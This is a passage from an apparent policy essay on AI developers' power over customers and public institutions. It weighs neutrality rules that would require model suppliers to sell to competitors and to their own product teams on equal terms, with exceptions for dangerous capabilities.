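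A legislature that used a developer's model would be in a weak position if the model ran on the developer's machines and the developer could cut off access, as Anthropic did to Windsurf. The legislature could demand terms like those in the US defence department's former contract with Anthropic, under which the company could neither see prompts nor shut the model down. It would also need enough compute, because a developer running thousands of copies of a model could still outmatch an institution that could run only ten.

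### Neutrality rules for suppliers

Ramzanali and Wheeler want laws that stop developers from discriminating against customers who compete with them. Such a rule would have helped Windsurf. It would also give small customers more bargaining power, because they could complain about a supplier without fearing that it would cut them off.

However, a neutrality rule that covered only outside customers could backfire. Suppose a developer could earn $30 million a month by selling a new model to everyone, but competitors would use it to take $40 million a month from the developer's own products. Without the rule, the developer would sell to everyone except those competitors. If the rule made it sell to everyone or no one, it would keep the model for its own products, because selling would lose it $10 million a month.

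A stronger rule would treat the developer's product teams as customers too. If Anthropic used a new model in Claude Code, Cursor could buy access the same day on similar terms, so Anthropic would have to compete by making a better coding tool. This would prevent the strategy Kantrowitz described, in which a developer withholds its best model and builds products that nobody else can match.

A neutrality rule would need exceptions for dangerous abilities. Anthropic has good reasons not to sell Mythos 5.2 to anyone who asks, but it could hold its own Claude Security to the same conditions as other firms' products.

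Even the stronger rule would not cover internal research. A developer could obey it by keeping the model out of all its products and using it only to build a successor. To prevent that, the law would have to count research as a use that gives everyone else a right to buy access, which would make it very close to Brinton's rule.
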